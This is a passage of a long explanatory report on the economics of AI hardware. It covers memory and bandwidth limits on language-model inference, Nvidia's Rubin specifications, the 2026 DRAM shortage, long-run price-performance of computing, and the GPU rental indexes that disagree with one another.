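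Most of a language model's working space is the key-value cache. It stores some intermediate results for every token so that the model need not compute them again when it compares each new token with the earlier ones. If a model has 60 layers (successive stages of calculation) and stores 2,000 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, its cache grows by 60 × 2,000 × 2 = 240,000 bytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then fills 24 GB, and each user needs a separate cache. Companies routinely plan for conversations of that length. For example, one of Nvidia's projections for Rubin assumes a trillion-parameter model with 128,000 tokens in the cache.

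Training needs more memory than inference because the computer also stores a correction for each parameter and usually some running averages of past corrections. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) divides a GPU's memory in bytes by six to get a rough upper bound on the number of parameters it can train. By that rule, an H100 can train at most 13 billion parameters and a Blackwell Ultra chip 48 billion. For inference at 4 bits per parameter, the same chips could hold up to 160 billion and 576 billion parameters.

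Engineers can cut the memory needed for training by up to a factor of five, with 20% more computation, by discarding some intermediate results and recomputing them later. Gholami and colleagues also report that rounding a trained model to 4 bits reduces its accuracy only slightly, while going below 4 bits is much harder. They noticed that researchers tended to design larger models each time GPU memory grew, so memory capacity seems to have influenced which models people tried.

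### Why generating text depends on bandwidth

A language model does one multiply-add, or two operations, per parameter to produce one token. A large model has far too many parameters to keep on the processor, so the chip fetches each one from memory, uses it once and discards it. The chip must then fetch them all again for the next token, because each token depends on the one before it and the two normally cannot be computed in one pass.

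For a single user, the speed limit is therefore

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A Rubin GPU has a memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s. If it runs a model with 100 billion parameters at 8 bits, it reads 100 GB per token and can produce at most 192 tokens a second. Faster arithmetic would not raise this limit, but storing the parameters in 4 bits would double it.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. A trillion-parameter model with 30 billion active parameters reads only 15 GB per token at 4 bits per parameter. Two Rubin GPUs can hold the whole model and have a combined bandwidth of 38.4 TB/s, so the limit is 2,560 tokens a second if they share the work perfectly. This design reduces the bandwidth needed but not the capacity, because all trillion parameters have to stay in memory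 in case the next token uses different ones.

A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does per byte it moves from memory. Generating text for one user takes two operations per parameter, so its intensity is 1 with 16-bit parameters, 2 with 8-bit parameters and 4 with 4-bit parameters.

Gholami and colleagues measured this effect by running two models of similar size, BERT-Base and GPT-2, on an Intel server processor. BERT-Base processes all the tokens of a text together, so it uses each parameter many times each time it is fetched from memory. GPT-2 generates one token at a time, so it has to fetch the parameters again for each token. GPT-2 took much longer, even though it did no more arithmetic.

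### The roofline rule and batching

The roofline rule combines the two limits:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Attainable speed rises in proportion to intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. Rubin's peak at 8 bits is 17,500 TFLOP/s without sparsity. For one user, at an intensity of 2 operations per byte, memory can support only 19.2 TB/s × 2 = 38.4 TFLOP/s, or about 0.2% of the peak. To reach the peak, a program needs an intensity of 17,500 ÷ 19.2, or about 911 operations per byte.

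The usual way to get closer is batching, or serving many users in the same pass. The chip fetches each parameter once and applies it to one token from every user, so with *B* users it does 2*B* operations per fetch. The table shows the limits for the 100-billion-parameter model on one Rubin GPU, excluding the key-value caches.

| Users | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Share of peak arithmetic |
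|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 192 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 192 | 19,200 | 22% |
| 456 | 192 | 87,500 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 87.5 | 87,500 | 100% |

The chip can serve up to about 456 users at once without each additional user slowing the others. Beyond that, arithmetic speed becomes the limit and everyone slows down. A company with many customers can therefore produce tokens far more cheaply than a person running the same model alone on the same chip.

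Caches reduce this throughput, because users share the parameters but each has a separate cache for their conversation. In the example, the GPU has 188 GB left after loading the parameters. If every user has a 24 GB cache, only seven users fit, and the chip has to read 100 GB of parameters and 168 GB of cache for each round of tokens. It can do that about 72 times a second, which produces a total of roughly 500 tokens a second instead of 87,500.

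Operators can move some of the cache to the host processor's memory, and *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) lists this as one use of the new system's faster link between processors. Each pair of Rubin GPUs can reach up to 1.5 TB this way, but at no more than 1.8 TB/s, about a twentieth of their own memory bandwidth.

Mixtures of experts also make batching harder. If each token uses 3% of the parameters, a typical parameter is used for only three of every hundred users in the batch, so it takes about 15,000 users to get the same reuse.

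A model has all of a prompt's tokens at the start, unlike those of its reply, so it can process them together, as BERT does, even for one user. Training also processes tokens together. Peak arithmetic speed is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast a chip trains a model or processes a document, while bandwidth is usually the better guide to how fast it generates text.

### How far arithmetic has outrun bandwidth

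Gholami and colleagues trace the term "memory wall" for this problem to a 1995 argument by William Wulf and Sally McKee. Suppose a processor finds 80% of the data it needs in its cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, and fetches the other 20%, or one access in five, from DRAM, the computer's ordinary working memory. If each DRAM access takes more than five clock cycles, memory limits the program's speed no matter how fast the processor is. Wulf and McKee predicted that the gap between processor and memory speed would keep widening because processor speed was growing at a faster exponential rate.

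That prediction held. Gholami and colleagues used as their baseline the computer on which LeCun's group reported training LeNet-5, a later digit-reading network, in 1998. Over about 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 60,000-fold, while DRAM bandwidth grew 100-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips grew 30-fold. Every two years, arithmetic speed tripled and DRAM bandwidth grew 1.6-fold, so the number of operations per byte needed to keep a processor busy doubled about every 2.2 years.

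These figures somewhat overstate the gap for AI, because switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers doubled how many numbers the same bandwidth can deliver.

Newer figures show that the gap is still growing. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, GPU memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. At those rates, operations per byte double about every 2.5 years. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that 16-bit speed rose about sevenfold from Nvidia's A100 to the B200, while bandwidth rose about fourfold.

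Even that much bandwidth required a new kind of memory. Since 2016, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which stacks of DRAM chips sit next to the processor and communicate with it over a very wide connection.

Whether Rubin widens the gap depends on the precision. The B200 figures for 8 and 4 bits and for bandwidth come from CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, and the 16-bit figure comes from Epoch AI. All the speeds exclude sparsity.

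| | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4× |
| Peak at 16 bits | about 2,200 TFLOP/s | 4,000 TFLOP/s | 1.8× |
| Peak at 8 bits | 5,000 TFLOP/s | 17,500 TFLOP/s | 3.5× |
| Peak at 4 bits | 10,000 TFLOP/s | 35,000 TFLOP/s | 3.5× |
| Operations per byte to reach the 16-bit peak | 275 | 208 | 0.8× |
| Operations per byte to reach the 8-bit peak | 625 | 911 | 1.5× |

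Memory bandwidth, unusually, grew faster than 16-bit arithmetic speed, but it grew more slowly than arithmetic speed at 8 and 4 bits, where Nvidia concentrated its effort. Memory capacity stayed at 288 GB from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin.

Some companies instead put the memory on the processor itself. Groq fits hundreds of megabytes on a chip and reaches about 80 TB/s, while Cerebras builds a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with tens of gigabytes of memory and petabytes per second of bandwidth. These designs have less capacity per chip than designs with separate memory. At 500 MB per chip, storing a trillion parameters at 4 bits each would take 1,000 chips. Nvidia now offers Groq racks alongside its own, and projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on trillion-parameter models when customers combine them.

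### Nvidia's revision of Rubin

Nvidia listed a higher memory bandwidth for Rubin until October 2026. When Spheron, a cloud company, copied Nvidia's specification table on 16 August, it showed 22 TB/s per GPU and 1,580 TB/s per rack. Nvidia's page now lists 19.2 TB/s and 1,400 TB/s, about 13% and 11% lower.

The smaller HGX Rubin NVL8 system, which has eight GPUs, had larger cuts. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, its total bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 TB/s, or 26%, and its memory from 2.3 to 2 TB. Nvidia also lowered the speed of the links between GPUs by about 17%, but raised the speed of the network connections between racks.

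Nvidia said the earlier numbers were preliminary targets and the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). It added that independent benchmarks had used production hardware all along, so their results stand. This account is plausible, and CUDO Compute had warned buyers that early units might fall short of 22 TB/s, but it does not explain why the system could not reach the target.

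The speed limit for a single user is proportional to bandwidth, so the 100-billion-parameter model's limit drops from 220 tokens a second to 192. Analysts who copied the old table also need to correct their comparisons. The 2.74-fold gain over Blackwell Ultra that *Vera Rubin NVL72* calculated in January is now 2.4-fold.

### What a megabyte has cost

Most long-run charts of memory prices use a list by John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, that starts in 1957. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* uses it, and Stanford's *Memory Prices* extends it to 2026 with prices from Amazon. The list records the lowest price any retailer advertised, so most buyers paid more, and it doesn't adjust for inflation. The table also includes some other kinds of prices, which are not strictly comparable.

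| Date | Price per megabyte | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| December 1988 | $850 | Sun's list price for a workstation upgrade |
| 1990 | roughly $50 to $100 | cheapest retail (McCallum) |
| 2000 | about $1 | cheapest retail (McCallum) |
| 2010 | about 2 cents | cheapest retail (McCallum) |
| 2018 | about 0.8 cents | server memory, at the peak of an earlier shortage (Counterpoint) |
| 2020 | about 0.3 cents | cheapest retail (McCallum) |
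| Third quarter of 2026 | 1.5 cents | average over all DRAM (Counterpoint) |

The price of a megabyte of memory halved about every two years on average from 1990 to 2020. Each halving took well under two years until 2010 and nearly four years in the decade after that. From 1990 to 2026, the average was one halving every three years. By this rough comparison, a megabyte in late 2026 cost about as much as in 2010 or 2011.

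At these prices, 500 GB of memory, enough for a trillion parameters at 4 bits, would have cost $25 million to $50 million in 1990. It cost about $1,500 in 2020 and about $7,600 in the third quarter of 2026.

### The shortage of 2026

Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, estimates that DRAM makers took in nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that shipments, counted in bits, rose only about 4%. This implies that the average price per bit rose by a factor of about 4.69 ÷ 1.04 = 4.5.

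Prices of individual chips are consistent with this. The contract price that large buyers negotiate with manufacturers for a standard 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose 5.5-fold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. An 8-gigabit chip of the older DDR4 type reached $27.50 in October 2026, so DDR4 now costs more per bit than DDR5.

The main cause is demand from AI data centres, which need ordinary memory as well as the HBM used in GPUs. HBM revenue nearly doubled over the year, but its share of total DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter because revenue from ordinary memory grew faster. Counterpoint attributes the growth in ordinary memory to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling other software. Much of that software runs on ordinary processors with ordinary memory, so data centres are competing with PC and phone makers for the same chips.

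Supply has not kept up. According to a forecast by the research firm TrendForce, summarised in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), manufacturers are prioritising server products and running into limits in production, packaging and testing. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that manufacturers are also restricting shipments. Han's industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two or three quarters. That would be a sharp reversal, since the industry's shipments were still growing in the third quarter.

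Prices were still rising at the end of 2026, but more slowly. TrendForce expected fourth-quarter contract prices to rise another 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% for HBM. In November it predicted that ordinary DRAM prices would rise faster again in early 2027. The chairman of the memory company Transcend instead expects prices to level off and sees little chance of a fall. Manufacturers expect supply to stay tight into 2028 or later.

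The shortage has begun to affect accelerators too. Counterpoint expects the price of HBM4, which Rubin uses, to approach $4 per gigabit, at which the 288 GB on one GPU would cost about $9,200. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes trial versions of Rubin's successor with as little as 192 GB, a third less than Rubin has.

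## What a dollar of computing buys

Price-performance is the speed a dollar buys when purchasing a chip, or the number of operations it buys when renting one. For anyone with a fixed budget, it matters more than the speed of a single chip, because a chip that is twice as fast at twice the price gives them no more computing. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. Its ordinary cores peak at 67 TFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, so a dollar bought about 2.6 billion FLOP/s. A buyer who could use the chip's 16-bit matrix units got 38 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

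### Choices that change the answer

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows an H100 renting for about $2.80 an hour in March 2026. A year of continuous use at that rate costs $24,500, nearly as much as buying the chip, but the rent also covers the rest of the server, the electricity, the building and the owner's profit. At peak 16-bit speed, a dollar of rent buys about 1.3 billion billion operations.

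The chip is also only part of a machine's price. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gives the example of a $218 processor in an $809 Dell PC in late 2005. Nvidia's P100 cost about $6,000 in 2016, according to Blockworks' *Friday Charts*, but a server with eight of them cost about $129,000, or $16,000 per GPU. For new H100 servers in 2026, Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* reports a median asking price of $40,555 per GPU. The processors account for 27%, 37% and roughly 64% of these totals. Because that share changes, chip prices and server prices show different rates of progress over time.

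Most GPU studies measure performance by the peak speed on the specification sheet, while studies of ordinary processors tend to use test programs. Test programs are closer to what users get, but their results differ. Nordhaus compared two suites of office software on the same 30 PCs over 11 months. Performance per dollar improved 46% a year on one and 27% on the other, and the publishers could not explain the difference.

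Numerical precision matters even more. In a 2019 estimate cited by Epoch AI, GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit calculations but every 1.8 years for 16-bit multiply-adds, though the faster figure was based on only nine data points. If a study lets precision fall over time, part of the improvement it measures comes from using shorter numbers.

Adjusting for inflation matters least over short periods. Epoch AI's growth rate for 2023 to 2025 is 49% a year after adjusting for consumer prices and 45% without adjustment. Since the early 1990s, the adjustment has compounded to a factor of about two. Over longer periods, the choice of index can make a large difference. Nordhaus found that from 1850 to 2006 the cost of computing fell 7 trillion-fold relative to prices in general, but 73 trillion-fold relative to wages.

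### The long record

Nordhaus, a Yale economist, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from the abacus to the PCs of 2006. He measured speed relative to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He used addition times for early machines and test programs such as SPEC, a standard set of real applications, for modern ones. The cost of each machine includes 10% interest and 10% depreciation a year, spread over 2,000 hours of use, plus running costs.

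Joining different speed tests end to end could let errors build up over a trillion-fold range. As a check, a colleague of Nordhaus timed 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell PC. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as hand calculation, close to the index's figure of 410 billion.

Almost all of the fall in cost came after about 1944. It was fastest from 1985 to 1995, when the computing a dollar bought more than doubled every year, and it was only a little slower over the next decade. By Nordhaus's measure, the real price of computing power fell 44% a year from 1990 to 2002, while the US government's index for personal computers fell only 25% a year from 1990 to 2004. Government statisticians priced features such as memory and disk size instead of measuring speed directly. A PC also contains a case, disks and software, which get cheaper more slowly than processors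 do.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) continued the record to 2022. It matched SPEC scores to launch prices for processors, mostly server processors, and added a separate series for GPUs at 32-bit precision. In its tables, the column headed "%" gives base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100, so an entry of 19.5 means growth of 57% a year. The table below converts both studies to ordinary growth rates.

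| Period | What the study priced | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1995 | whole computers (Nordhaus) | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | whole computers (Nordhaus) | 84% | 1.1 years |
| 2000–2005 | ordinary processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2015 | ordinary processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 23% | 3.4 years |
| 2015–2022 | ordinary processors (Coyle and Hampton) | 3% | 21 years |
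| 2006–2015 | GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 39% | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 21% | 3.7 years |

The 3% figure for recent processors averages four quite different results. On SPEC's test of how fast a machine finishes a single floating-point task, the cost of computing rose by about 15% a year after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar work pushed up the price of processors that do well on this test. Without it, the average improvement is about 9% a year.

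From 2000 to 2022, the speed at which processors finish a single task rose roughly 15-fold to 22-fold per dollar. The number of tasks they can finish in a given time rose 400-fold to 550-fold per dollar, because newer processors have many cores working in parallel. Buyers whose programs could not use several cores missed most of the improvement.

Coyle and Hampton write in their abstract that the decline in cost slowed in the mid-2010s "but not earlier". The journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), dates the slowdown to 2010. Neither date fits their results for ordinary processors very well, since annual growth fell by more than half after 2005, about when heat stopped clock rates from rising.

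They also tried to combine processors and GPUs into one index, but had no data on how much computing people did on each. If GPUs made up 1% of use in 2006 and their share grew 10% a year, the combined index improved by 4% a year after 2015, compared with 21% if the share grew 30% a year. Price-performance for the whole market therefore depends at least as much on which chips people buy as on what the chips can do.

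### GPUs from 2006 to 2021

Until recently, the usual estimate of growth in GPU speed per dollar came from Epoch AI's 2022 study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. At a fixed 32-bit precision, speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72 years). It therefore grew about 33% a year, or roughly 70-fold over the 15 years.

The doubling time was 2.95 years for the subset of the data containing the best-value GPU in each month, and 2.07 years for a subset of 26 models that AI researchers had used. Epoch AI attributed part of the faster rate to researchers moving from middling GPUs in the early years to the best ones later. It settled on a doubling time of 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

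The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its data stop before the H100, and it measures 32-bit arithmetic even though AI developers had already moved most of their work to 16-bit matrix units.

### The gain since 1990

No single study covers 1990 to 2025, but Nordhaus's record can be joined to a GPU series in 2006. Nordhaus's speeds refer to a standard 32-bit word and both GPU series use 32-bit arithmetic, so precision stays roughly constant.

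| Stretch | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2006 | 10,000× | 33,000× |
| 2006–2025 | 125× | 580× |
| Whole period | 1.2 million× | 19 million× |

The low estimate for 1990 to 2006 applies Nordhaus's average rate for 1990–2002, 57.5% a year in natural logarithms, to all 16 years, for a factor of e^(16 × 0.575), or about 10,000. The high estimate uses his separate rates for the years before and after 1995, for a factor of e^(5 × 0.743 + 11 × 0.608), or about 33,000. The low estimate for 2006 to 2025 extends Coyle and Hampton's GPU trend by three years. The high estimate extends Epoch AI's 2.07-year doubling time for AI researchers' GPUs, for a factor of 2^(19 ÷ 2.07), or about 580.

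Joining the PC and GPU figures at 2006 is the weak point, because it assumes that a dollar bought equally useful arithmetic on either that year, although GPUs were already better value for highly parallel work.

A direct comparison of old and new machines avoids that problem. The 1993 Gateway 486 delivered 2.4 MFLOP/s at 64 bits and cost about $6,300 in 2023 money, so a dollar bought about 24,000 bit-operations per second. An H100 server at $40,555 per GPU provides 53 billion bit-operations per second per dollar from its ordinary 32-bit cores, about 2 million times as many. Compared with the Sun-4/260 at $84,000, the gain is 21 million-fold. The comparison with the 486 somewhat overstates the gain, because it uses the H100's peak speed but the 486's measured speed. At the 20% to 70% of peak that AI training usually reaches, the gain over the 486 is between 0.4 million-fold and 1.5 million-fold.

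The two methods agree fairly well, so a dollar probably buys 1 million to 20 million times as much general arithmetic as it did around 1990. Over 35 years, that means a doubling every 1.4 to 1.8 years. The gain for neural networks is about seven times as large, even after the correction for precision, because they can use the H100's matrix units.

### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

In 2026, Epoch AI published an analysis that weights chips by what customers actually spent on them. It covers 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and for each quarter it calculates

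performance per dollar = total speed of all chips sold ÷ total price of all chips sold

Average peak performance per dollar, weighted by each chip's share of quarterly spending, rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second per 2025 dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which corresponds to doubling every 1.7 years.

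Most of the growth came in a single year. The averages below come from Epoch AI's estimates of spending and performance for each chip.

| Quarter | Share of spending on Blackwell chips | Average performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

From 2023 to mid-2024, average speed per dollar improved by only 6% a year. By then, about 70% of the money was going to the H100 and its close relative, the H200, and the H100's price had fallen only from $30,000 to $28,000. Another 10% of spending in the second quarter of 2024 went to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China. It gave a little over a third as much speed per dollar as the H100. Once Nvidia was shipping Blackwell chips in volume, the average roughly doubled in a year.

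The growth rate depends on the method because the data cover so few quarters and include one large jump. The gain from the first quarter to the last is 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. The fitted rate is higher because it uses every quarter, and the average dipped during 2023 before climbing later. Anyone doing a similar analysis with data only through mid-2024 would have concluded that progress had stalled.

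Over a longer period, Epoch AI compares the P100 of 2016 with the GB300 version of Blackwell Ultra. The GB300 is about 200 times as fast and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so it gives about 37 times as much speed per dollar. Over nine years, that is also a gain of 49% a year.

Part of this gain comes from shorter number formats, even after the correction for precision. Epoch AI's rating of the GB300 matches its peak at 4 bits, a format for which Nvidia built extra hardware. With the 8-bit rating of the closely related B300, the gain since the P100 is roughly 22-fold and the doubling time is two years instead of 1.7. The same change lowers the market average for late 2025 from 2.3 to about 1.8.

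Using server prices moves the result in the opposite direction. The eight-GPU P100 server cost about $21,600 per GPU in 2025 money. Hashrate Index's 2026 asking price for a B300 server is $68,035 per GPU, about three times as much, so the gain per dollar is nearly 60-fold.

Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 have the best price-performance in Epoch AI's data. They score 5.9 and 4.4 on the scale in the table, compared with 2.3 for Nvidia's GB300. But the prices aren't directly comparable. Nvidia's include its large profit, while Epoch AI uses what Google and Amazon pay the manufacturers, because they designed these chips mainly for their own data centres. The TPU v6e would lose its advantage over the GB300 if Google sold it at 2.5 times that cost, and Trainium2 would lose its advantage at 1.9 times. Customers who rent these chips also pay Google's or Amazon's margin, so the low cost mostly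 benefits the two companies. Excluding both chips lowers the market average for late 2025 by only about 6%.

### The rise in rents in 2026

Rental prices for older GPUs fell until late 2025, and until then most people in the industry expected them to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about one-year H100 contracts, which customers partly prepay. The middle of its price range fell from $3.05 an hour in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025.

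Then the price rose almost 40% in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026. One-year renters had last paid that much in the second quarter of 2024. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from AI agents, especially Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and from image and video generation. The memory shortage pushed rents up further. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some cloud companies responded by delaying or cancelling new data centres. By April, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps clients find GPUs to rent and sells them price data, so it has an interest in a busy market, but later figures from other firms also show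 rising rents.

Rents for newer chips rose faster. Tunguz, an investor, reported in April that the B200's hourly rent on an index run by the data company Ornn had risen 114% in six weeks, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* (2026) cites figures from another data company, Silicon Data, that show further increases from May to November. The B200's spot rent, the price for immediate use, rose 28%, while rents on 12-month contracts rose 22% and those on 24-month contracts 14%. Rents on longer contracts probably rose less because both sides expect the shortage to ease before the contracts end.

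A rise in rent can be converted into lost years of progress by comparing it with Epoch AI's 49% trend:

years cancelled = log(1 + rise in rent) ÷ log(1.49)

At 49% a year, the computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.49², or 2.2, in two years. A 120% rise in rent also multiplies the price by 2.2, so it cancels two years of that growth for someone who keeps renting the same chip. The B200's rise in March and April cancelled 1.9 years, and the 28% rise from May to November cancelled about seven more months. Only renters lose from these increases. A company that bought its GPUs in 2025 still has the price-performance it paid for, and can now charge more to rent them out.

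### Why rental indexes disagree

CF Benchmarks (2026), a company that publishes financial indexes, wrote in July that no transparent reference price for renting H100s was widely established. The available figures for the H100 in 2026 show why that is a problem:

| Measure | Date | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | April | 2.10–2.70 |
| Composite index (SemiAnalysis) | March | 2.80 |
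| Completed rentals at specialist cloud companies (EconoTimes) | 16 October | 2.74 |
| Median advertised price, no commitment (EconoTimes) | 12–18 October | 3.53 |
| Nebius's list price, no commitment (TMTPost) | from 1 October | 4.50 |
| Implied rental price (EconoTimes) | 28 November | 2.95 |

The October figures alone differ by 64%. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) warns against comparing its two figures directly, since one comes from completed deals and gives more weight to large ones, while the other is the midpoint of 36 advertised prices. Large customers rarely pay the advertised price. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* (2026) covers the list prices of a single cloud company, Nebius, which raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October.

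Contract terms explain much of the rest. Most rentals by value run for months or years at privately negotiated, unpublished prices. Some short-term prices are low because the provider can take the machine back at any moment. AIMultiple (2026) found that in November these rentals cost about 46% less than ordinary hourly rentals of the same modern GPU, excluding the cost of restarting interrupted work.

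Advertised hourly prices also change slowly. According to SemiAnalysis, providers leave them unchanged for long periods, so when demand rises, machines sell out before prices change. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which combines cloud companies' prices with the contract survey, stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October 2025 to March 2026, while one-year contract prices rose almost 40% and hourly rentals sold out. The index rejects implausibly large jumps and carries old prices forward for a while when a provider's data are missing. These rules keep errors out, but they may also have made the index slow to reflect the shortage.

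An index of completed deals responds faster to changes in rent. *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports that Ornn builds its index only from recorded transactions. In April, Ornn's figure for the B200 was $4.95 an hour, while SemiAnalysis's composite was $3.68. But in a shortage, completed deals for immediate use come from the most desperate customers, so such an index may overstate what most customers pay. SemiAnalysis describes customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's cloud.

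The choice of index can reverse the ranking of the chips. The table below compares Nebius's October list prices with the November prices from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which gives no method for its figures. Speed is again peak bit-operations per second.

| Chip | Nebius list price per hour | Speed per dollar (H100 = 1) | Implied price per hour | Speed per dollar (H100 = 1) |
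|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $4.50 | 1.00 | $2.95 | 1.00 |
| H200 | $5.40 | 0.83 | $6.88 | 0.43 |
| B200 | $8.50 | 1.34 | $9.52 | 0.78 |
| B300 | $9.50 | 1.67 | $10.85 | 0.96 |

A Blackwell Ultra chip gives 2.3 times as much speed per dollar of purchase price as an H100. At Nebius's list prices the advantage shrinks to 1.7 times, and at the implied prices there is none. SemiAnalysis similarly concluded in the spring that the H100 can be the best value for training, while large mixture-of-experts models run best on the newest systems.

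The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory and higher memory bandwidth, and on EconoTimes's figures it rents for more than twice as much. This suggests that renters are paying extra for the better memory. Many customers in 2026 were renting GPUs to generate text, a task that memory usually limits. Others were happy with older chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep older GPUs useful long after faster ones appear. In its comparison, the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs.

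## Which gains can be multiplied together

Between the Sun-4/260 and the H100, the clock rate rose 120-fold, memory 10,000-fold and peak arithmetic speed 20 million-fold. These gains should not be multiplied together, because the 20 million-fold figure is already the whole gain in peak speed. Multiplying it by the other two would overstate that gain 1.2 million times, giving a 24 trillion-fold speedup that no program could achieve.

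Calvin Hsia made a calculation of this kind for a conference slide and posted it on a developer blog run by Microsoft (2005). Hsia multiplied the clock rate of each computer by its memory:

| Year | Machine | Clock (MHz) | Memory (MB) | MHz × MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | PDP-8 minicomputer | 0.066 | 0.004 | 0.000264 |
| 1981 | IBM PC | 4.77 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| 1991 | PC clone | 66 | 1 | 66 |
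| 2005 | Tablet PC | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000,000 |

Hsia put the gain from first to last at a factor of 10 billion, though the table's figures give 15 billion. A reader replied that the PDP-8 line was wrong. The machine's memory held 4,096 words of 12 bits, or 6,144 bytes, and its cycle took 1.5 microseconds, which makes the clock rate about 0.67 MHz. With those corrections, the gain is a factor of about 1 billion.

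Hsia's slide was called "My Toys" and was not a technical argument. Hsia went on to compare the ratio with that of a Boeing 747's 40,000 horsepower to a person's 0.17. But horsepower is a rate of doing work, so an engine with twice the horsepower can do a given job in half the time. Megahertz times megabytes is not a rate, and doubling it may not change a program's running time.

### Clock rate is already in the arithmetic speed

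Peak FLOP/s is operations per cycle times clock rate, so it already includes any gain in clock rate. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how a GPU constantly changes its clock rate to control heat and power, sometimes by hundreds of megahertz several times a second. When the clock slows, FLOP/s falls in proportion because each cycle still does the same work.

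The roughly 20-million-fold gain from the Sun to the H100 is the product of two increases. Operations per cycle on ordinary cores rose about 170,000-fold, from 0.2 to 33,792, and clock speed rose about 120-fold. Multiplying the total by 120 again would count the clock speed increase twice.

Hsia's index avoids that mistake because it doesn't include arithmetic speed. It uses clock rate instead, which leaves out the work done per cycle. The reader who corrected the table also noticed this omission and pointed out that a PDP-8 needed two cycles to add 12-bit numbers, while a 2005 processor could add 32-bit or 64-bit numbers in one.

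### Memory decides what fits

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, lists three limits on a program: how fast the machine does arithmetic, how fast it moves data, and how much data it can hold. The first two are rates. Capacity is a threshold, so a program whose data already fits gains nothing from more capacity.

The full results of Yeo's MS-DOS test show the threshold. Yeo ran four sizes of the same language model, all with 32-bit parameters, so the three larger ones need about 60, 168 and 440 MB for their parameters alone. Speeds are in tokens per second, and a dash means no result.

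| Machine | Rated clock | Memory | 260,000 parameters | 15 million | 42 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 486 PC (1990s) | 66 MHz | 32 MB | 2.08 | – | – | – |
| Pentium MMX laptop (1996) | 200 MHz | 96 MB | 15.3 | 0.43 | – | – |
| Pentium III PC (2001) | 667 MHz | 512 MB | 80.0 | 2.35 | 0.89 | – |
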